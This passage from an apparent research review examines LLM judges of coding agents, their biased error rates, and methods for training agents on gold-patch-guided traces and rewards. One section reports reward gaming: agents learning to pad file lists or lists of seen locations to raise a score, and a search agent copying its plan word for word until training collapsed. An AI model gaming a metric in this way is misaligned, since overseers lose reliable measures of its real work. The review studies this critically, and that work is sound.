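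| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Correct patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The ranges are wide partly because the agents failed on different tasks. But even on the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight OpenHands submissions on the same issues. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Faulty tests don't seem to explain the gap, since GPT-5.5 disputed the failures of strong and weak agents about equally often.

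Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before seeing any verdicts, and compared each pair using three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. On average, a judge misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 points. In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. For example, the resolve rate of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.4 points after an update to its settings and scaffold, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts implied a gain of 9.6 points.

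No judge significantly reversed the order of two versions, probably because the judges were more lenient towards stronger agents. This leniency exaggerates a real difference instead of reversing it, as in the last row of the first table.

A significant reversal did occur on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The benchmark's company policy forbids agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol was instructed to judge whether the agent had followed the policy, but the benchmark's own score depends only on the final state of the database, so the verdicts partly reflected violations that the benchmark doesn't score.

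### Why correcting the scores is difficult

Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version works only if those rates stay the same. In the example where the judge is more lenient towards B, correcting B's score with A's error rates gives (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70, although B's true rate is 0.55. The correction widens B's lead over A from 6 points to 10. In Li's data, corrections of this kind raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated four agents and found that a single shared correction never recovered the right ranking in 250 attempts.

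Li recommends estimating the difference between two versions of an agent by testing both on a random sample of tasks, and using the judge's verdicts on all the tasks only to make the estimate more precise. The gain is small. With 80 sampled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference was 14.2 points wide with the judge and 14.9 without it. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge's verdicts add little information about the difference. Li calculates that detecting a 5-point difference on future tasks could take about 778 tasks without a judge and 613 with a fairly informative one.

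### How far the result applies to plans

Li's study concerns patches, but the arithmetic also applies to plans if we replace the resolved tasks with the reference steps that an agent actually covered. If agent A covers 60% of the steps and agent B 55%, the same error rates would produce the same reversal in recall.

The size of the errors is probably different when a model judges plans rather than patches. A judge of plans is given the reference step, and deciding whether two descriptions match should be easier than deciding whether a patch works without running it.

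A judge's errors could easily differ between agents, because agents vary greatly in how much they write down, as the coverage scores in SWE-RPG suggest. A vague step such as "handle edge cases" might match several reference steps, so a lenient judge could favour an agent that writes vaguely.

Trace length could also affect the accuracy of a judge that reads the whole run. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of traces, but 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since longer runs tend to involve harder tasks.

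In one experiment, Li found little evidence that persuasive writing sways judges. For 100 issues, the judges assessed each patch twice, once alone and once with the agent's closing message. Adding the message changed the acceptance rate of failed patches by −1.5 to +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and no change was statistically significant. This result may not apply to grading traces, because a closing message is much shorter than a trace and these judges could check it against the code.

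Judge errors are also harder to measure for plans than for patches, which tests can grade by the thousands. No test can determine whether two plan steps mean the same thing, so researchers have to ask people and usually check only a small sample.

### What a check of 50 cases establishes

In SWE-RPG, Zhou and colleagues found that the judge and people agreed on the stage of the first deviation in 46 of 50 failed runs. That is 92% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%, so the judge could be wrong in about 3% to 19% of cases. Narrowing the interval to about 3 points on either side would take roughly 310 runs.

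The check also can't show whether the judge is equally accurate for every agent. The study has 18 combinations of scaffold and model, so a sample of 50 averages fewer than three runs from each. Even 25 runs from each of two agents would reveal only large differences in accuracy. If the judge were right on 24 of one agent's runs and 21 of the other's, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time.

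Raw agreement can also look high when most of the answers are the same. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 artificial customer-service traces, 100 correct and 300 with one deliberate fault each. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 297 of the faulty traces and all 100 correct ones. It was right 74% of the time, but its kappa is about zero because it couldn't tell the two groups apart.

To detect this problem, Mohammadi compared each faulty trace with the correct trace it came from. Another judge, Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty traces. It flagged the correct traces just as often, because the text it received was exactly the same.

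The same method would work for plans. A researcher could take a step that matches the reference, such as "return 0 for an empty list", change it to "return 1 for an empty list", and see whether the judge changes its verdict. Repeating this for each agent would show whether the judge is more lenient towards one agent's way of writing.

When Qwen2.5 14B saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of the 100 correct traces. With a sample this small, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. If only 5% of real traces were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong at that rate.

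### Giving the judge less to decide

One way to reduce judge errors is to use exact matching before asking a model. RACE-Bench does this with names, locations and step types. A program applies the same rules to every agent, so it can't favor one agent's writing style. But it can reject a good match before the model evaluates it, as it did with the check for an empty timesheet. The 97% agreement reported by Liu and colleagues covers the whole procedure, not just the model's decisions.

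Exact matching is especially useful for questions about actions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) presents a search tool that can find, for instance, every trace in which an agent searched the project and then read at least three files. Six language models given the same queries had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of only 0.09 to 0.28. The tool scored 1 because its own results defined the correct answers.

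When a question needs a model's judgment, the judge can write an answer key before it sees any plan. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a guide to a project's code helps an agent plan changes. The judge first read the change request and the original code, then listed the places in the code that a correct solution must find and the ones that are easy to miss. It then scored each plan from 0 to 5 on whether the plan found the right places, avoided unrelated ones and gave sound reasons.

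For the timesheet bug, the key might state that a fix must change `average_hours`. A judge with that key would deduct points from a persuasive plan to hide the error in `print_report`, whereas a judge without a key might accept the plan's diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judges on 60 requests, 30 each for the scaffolds Codex and Terminus-2. All three judges preferred the plans written with the guide, which won more often than the others by 10 percentage points with every judge on Codex and by 13 to 27 points on Terminus-2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote both sets of plans, so a preference for its own writing wouldn't explain the result. Their agreement shows that the finding doesn't depend on one judge, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with human judgments, because models can share mistakes.

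An answer key written before grading can still be wrong, and the choice of reference can greatly affect the results. In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues compared the files in each plan with those in reference plans written by two models. On Codex, the guide raised recall from 55.4% to 69.7% against Claude Opus 4.8's reference plans, but only from 49.4% to 49.8% against GPT-5.5's.

A judge may also follow a wrong answer key when its own evidence contradicts it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows, but still marked the run as failed because of a false assessment attributed to an expert.

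A judge can also score several dimensions separately and identify the first step that went wrong, which makes its verdict easier to check. Oderinwale's judges received the bug report, the gold patch and the agent's response. They gave separate scores from 0 to 3 for the location, the type of edit, the quality of the plan and the explanation, then identified the first step that departed from the patch.

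Four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B) agreed little with one another, with average kappas of 0.12 to 0.16. Oderinwale also tested whether the judges' classifications could predict if a run had passed, from the outcome of the most similar run. The F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.363, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 for choosing a run at random, and only GPT-4o clearly did better than random choice. These models are old, and newer ones may agree more.

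The scoring instructions are also a problem because they treat the gold patch as the only right answer. The judge must decide whether the agent's plan would reproduce that patch. A plan to fix `average_hours` with an early return would not reproduce it, so the judge might give the plan a low quality score and name the early return as the first wrong step.

A judge can name the faulty step more easily when it has a clear procedure to check against. In Mohammadi's test, Qwen2.5 14B had the company's written procedure and named the exact step for 84% of the faults it detected. But each trace had only about six steps and at most one fault, while a coding agent's trace can have dozens of steps with no single correct order.

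## Using reference-aligned reasoning to train agents and predict their scores

If closeness to a reference measures something useful, training a model on work close to the reference should help it resolve more tasks, which tests can check without using the reference. Smaller experiments, such as changing how TraeAgent localizes code or giving GPT-5 hints based on the files other models viewed, did not clearly improve the agents. Training has produced larger gains, but most of the studies changed several things at once.

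### Building training traces from a gold patch

In supervised fine-tuning, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the traces of a stronger "teacher". Researchers often use rejection sampling, keeping only the teacher's runs that pass the tests. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Patches to Trajectories*, point out two drawbacks. The student imitates every step of a passing run, including the detours, and tasks the teacher never resolves provide no training data. Depending on the teacher, 65% to 70% of their training tasks were never resolved.

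The P2T method uses the gold patch to guide the teacher without showing it the patch. First, two language-model agents work backwards from the patch. One proposes the facts and milestones a developer would need to reach the fix, each with an action that would reveal or produce it. The other removes any item that gives away the patch or that a developer would have no reason to look for yet. The remaining items form a graph that shows which must come before others. The median task has 18 items, and two thirds of all items are facts that a developer could find by reading the code.

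One task comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A function that lists security rules ignored the user's filter, and the developers fixed it by changing one line to call a helper, `_filters_from_querystring`. The second agent rejected the item "the fix is to call this helper" but kept the fact that a neighbouring function uses the helper.

In the second phase, the teacher works on the task in segments of 10 steps:

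1. The teacher writes two possible continuations without seeing the patch or the graph.
2. A curator, which is another language model, may rewrite one step in each to lead towards an item in the graph. The teacher then continues from that step.
3. A program checks that every file and function named in the rewritten step has already appeared in the trace. An LLM judge checks that its claims follow from what the agent has seen.
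4. Each step scores the number of new items it establishes divided by the number available, or 0 if it establishes an item before its prerequisites.
5. The method picks the shortest segment whose total score is high enough, keeps the first half and repeats the process.

Only traces that end in a passing patch become training data. On the Moto task, the unguided teacher changed the wrong part of the library and broke an existing test. After the curator replaced an empty thought with a check of how the neighbouring function handles filters, the teacher found the helper and made the one-line fix.

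### How much of the gain comes from better traces

Ma and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the models resolved. SWE-Lego, the second baseline, uses the same traces as rejection sampling but does not train on steps that caused a tool error.

| Student and teacher | Rejection sampling | SWE-Lego | P2T, equal number of traces | P2T, all traces |
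|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6% | 40.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8% | 35.4% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

The full method gained 7.2 to 10.8 points over rejection sampling and cut the cost of running the student by about 15%. With equal numbers of traces, the gain was only 0.8 to 2.8 points, so most of the improvement came from having more traces, including traces for tasks the teacher could not resolve unaided. Ma and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the quality of each trace rather than the amount of data. Even the equal-sized comparison doesn't isolate quality, because only the P2T sample can include those harder tasks.

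Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. Rejection sampling with four attempts per task used about 20% more computing time than P2T, but the 32B student reached 43.2%, compared with 50.4% for P2T.

The most informative ablation removes the checks on rewritten steps. Without them, the curator still steers the teacher towards the graph, but it can mention a file or a cause that the agent has not yet seen. The 32B student's resolve rate fell from 50.4% to 43.2%. The 14B student's fell by 8.2 points to 35.0%, slightly below the 36.0% from rejection sampling. Steering towards the reference therefore helped little when the steps lacked evidence. A grader who measured only coverage of the reference could miss this difference, since naming the right function without evidence covers the same item as finding it through a careful search.

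Choosing a random segment from those that were equally effective, instead of the shortest one, lowered the 32B student's resolve rate by only 1.6 points. Neither ablation removes the graph. Testing a version that kept the checks and the preference for short segments but chose rewrites without the gold patch would show how much the reference adds.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the graph contains useful information by showing parts of it to the teachers. With only the issue, Qwen3-Coder-480B resolved 29% of the training tasks and GLM-5 resolved 35%. Adding the facts raised these rates to 65% and 61%, and the complete set of facts, reproduction script, analysis and plan raised them to 94% and 97%. The last result is unsurprising because a plan derived from the gold patch largely describes the fix. The gain from the facts alone is better evidence that the graph contains what a developer needs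 to find out.

They also measured how much of the graph the teachers covered when they couldn't see it. The fifth of runs with the lowest coverage succeeded 10% to 19% of the time, and the fifth with the highest coverage succeeded 53% to 66% of the time. As in RACE-Bench, differences in task difficulty could explain this gap, because each teacher attempted each task only once.

### A judge that chooses the next action

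Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, also use the gold patch to create training data, but they give it directly to an LLM judge. At each step, the agent proposes three or five actions. The judge reads the issue, the gold patch and the history of the run, then scores each action from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

- whether it follows a standard workflow, which includes running the existing tests and reproducing the bug
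- how much useful information it is likely to produce
- whether it advances the solution strategically
- whether it avoids errors and repetition

The agent carries out the action with the highest score. In another version, the judge compares pairs of segments, each five or seven steps long, and can see their results. The scores determine which actions appear in the traces but are not used as numerical rewards in training. The researchers then fine-tune the model on 500 traces that pass the tests.

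The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The errors are avoidable ones, such as opening a file that doesn't exist.

| Training data | Resolve rate | Runs that ran tests | Runs with an avoidable error | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.0% | 76.6% | – | – |
| Chosen by tests only | 36.6% | 81.7% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Judge chose from 3 actions | 39.3% | 86.9% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
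| Judge chose from 5 actions | 42.6% | 87.8% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Judge chose from 3 seven-step segments | 40.2% | 89.6% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Judge chose from 3 five-step segments | 40.5% | 87.1% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

The judge improved the resolve rate by 2.7 to 6.0 points over tests alone. Each condition used the same number of traces, so the gain can't come from having more of them. But Huang and colleagues did not test the judge without the gold patch, and much of what it rewards is unrelated to similarity to that patch. For example, it preferred viewing 400 lines of a file to viewing 200, and combining two commands to running only the first. A judge could make these choices without the patch. Fewer errors and less repetition could account for much of the improvement.

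The researchers also trained a stronger version of the model, which resolved 48.0% of tasks before this training. Training on traces chosen by the judge model raised the rate to 50.6%, and training on traces chosen by tests alone lowered it to 46.8%. The judge resolved only 43% itself, so Huang and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't have to be better at fixing bugs than the model it helps to train. This may work because the judge can see the gold patch, and a weaker judge without it might do worse. The 2.6-point gain could also be chance, since repeated runs of one agent can differ by that much.

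### Rewarding agents for finding the right files

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earn rewards more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether the final patch passes the tests. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, add two smaller rewards for progress during the run. One is for finding relevant files, which can be the files in the gold patch, and the other is for making tests pass. They define progress as

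Φ = 0.05 × file progress + 0.2 × test progress

and reward each step by the change in Φ. A file counts as 0.2 found when its path appears in a search result and as fully found when the agent reads it. File progress is the average over the relevant files. Test progress is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, minus a penalty if other tests break.

Suppose `stats.py` and `util.py` are the relevant files for the timesheet bug. Reading `stats.py` brings file progress to 1/2, for a total reward of 0.025, and reading it again earns nothing. An agent that uses an early return never creates `util.py`, so it can't earn the other half. *CodeScout* (2026), which trains agents only to locate code, avoids this problem by leaving out issues whose fixes create or delete files.

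Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with each reward removed in turn, except the reward for the final test result, which every version kept. This isolates the effect of the reference better than P2T's ablations do.

| Additional reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average steps on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| Relevant files | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| Test progress | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
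| Both | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

The file reward adds 1.1 to 1.8 points, whether or not the model also receives the test reward. Rewarding test progress helps more, and it doesn't require the agent to work in the same files as the developers. The differences may be slightly inflated because Cui and colleagues evaluated the models every five training steps and reported the best result. Giving either reward too much weight lowered the resolve rate.

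### What agents learn when the score is the target

A model trained to raise a score may improve only what the score measures. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained a small model to find the files in gold patches and compared several rewards. On SWE-bench Lite, a reward that weighted recall and precision equally raised precision from 48.5% to 64.8% and recall from 71.7% to 72.7%. A reward that favoured recall raised it to 75.8% but lowered precision to 47.0%. An agent trained on SWE-RPG's coverage score would have a similar incentive to list more requirements.

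Training can also make a score less informative about an agent. One of the rewards in *A^2Agent* (2026) is the share of relevant locations seen by the agent that appear in its answer. This is essentially one minus the usage drop in *ContextBench*. An agent could learn to list more of what it saw, which would increase the reward and lower its usage drop even if it didn't understand the code any better.

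An agent can adjust a written plan even more easily than a list of files, because it can change the text without changing its work. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a document-search agent for overlap between its plan and its later reasoning. The agent learned to copy the plan word for word, and training collapsed.

Requiring a passing patch, as Ma and Huang's groups do, limits this risk but doesn't remove it, because a trace can contain a correct fix and a plan that didn't guide it. Both groups also improved several properties of the traces at once, so their gains don't show that alignment itself helped. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on passing traces for the same tasks, with similar lengths and error rates, but with high alignment in one set and low alignment in the other. For the timesheet bug, one trace would create `safe_divide`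 and the other would add the early return after an equally careful investigation. If both copies then resolved the same share of new tasks, matching the developers' design would not have helped training.

### Predicting a full benchmark score from a few tasks

Process data could also be useful if it helped predict how an agent will perform on tasks it has not attempted. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use it to estimate an agent's full benchmark score after running only 10% of the tasks. Their method, PTA-IRT, builds on item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. It models the probability that an agent with ability θ resolves a task as

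P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones, and c and d are the lowest and highest possible probabilities. If a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, an agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is 1 higher has a 73% chance.

The method learns these values from the results and traces of earlier agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash summarizes each trace under four headings: the goal, the code explored, the edits made and the overall path. The method uses these summaries to adjust a and b for each earlier run. These adjustments affect which tasks it selects and, in a separate training stage, the task values it uses for prediction. A new agent then attempts only the selected tasks. The method uses the results to estimate the agent's ability and predict its chance of passing every other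 task.

The table gives the average error in the predicted score, in percentage points. For comparison, the last column gives a rough calculation of the expected error from estimating the score by the pass rate on a random 10% of the tasks, for an agent that resolves half of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | PTA-IRT | No summaries when selecting tasks | No summaries when training the predictor | Best earlier method | Random 10% |
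|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 6.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 13.0 | 5.4 |
| SWE-bench (full) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.9 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 4.4 |

Removing the summaries from task selection raises the average error across the four benchmarks from 4.1 to 5.4 points, and removing them from the predictor's training raises it to 6.8. So the summaries seem to add information beyond the pass/fail data, although the benefit varies and disappears in two of the eight comparisons. Duan and colleagues removed the summaries from only one stage at a time, so these figures don't show how the method would do with pass/fail data alone.

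The earlier methods all do worse than the random sample would, which makes PTA-IRT's large advantage over them less impressive. PTA-IRT beats the random sample on three benchmarks, but its error is nearly twice as large as the sample's on the full SWE-bench. Selecting tasks across the range of difficulty also matters more than the summaries. When the researchers instead chose the tasks with the highest information scores, regardless of difficulty, the average error rose to 17.6 points.

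These results provide little evidence about alignment, because PTA-IRT never scores how closely an agent matches the reference. The summarizer sees the gold patch, but only to help it describe different agents' work consistently, and it is instructed not to infer whether a patch is correct. The summaries also barely distinguish success from failure. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between summaries of a passing and a failing run on the same task was 0.158, compared with 0.153 for two runs with the same outcome. Replacing the summaries with recall and precision against a reference plan would test whether alignment improves the predictions.
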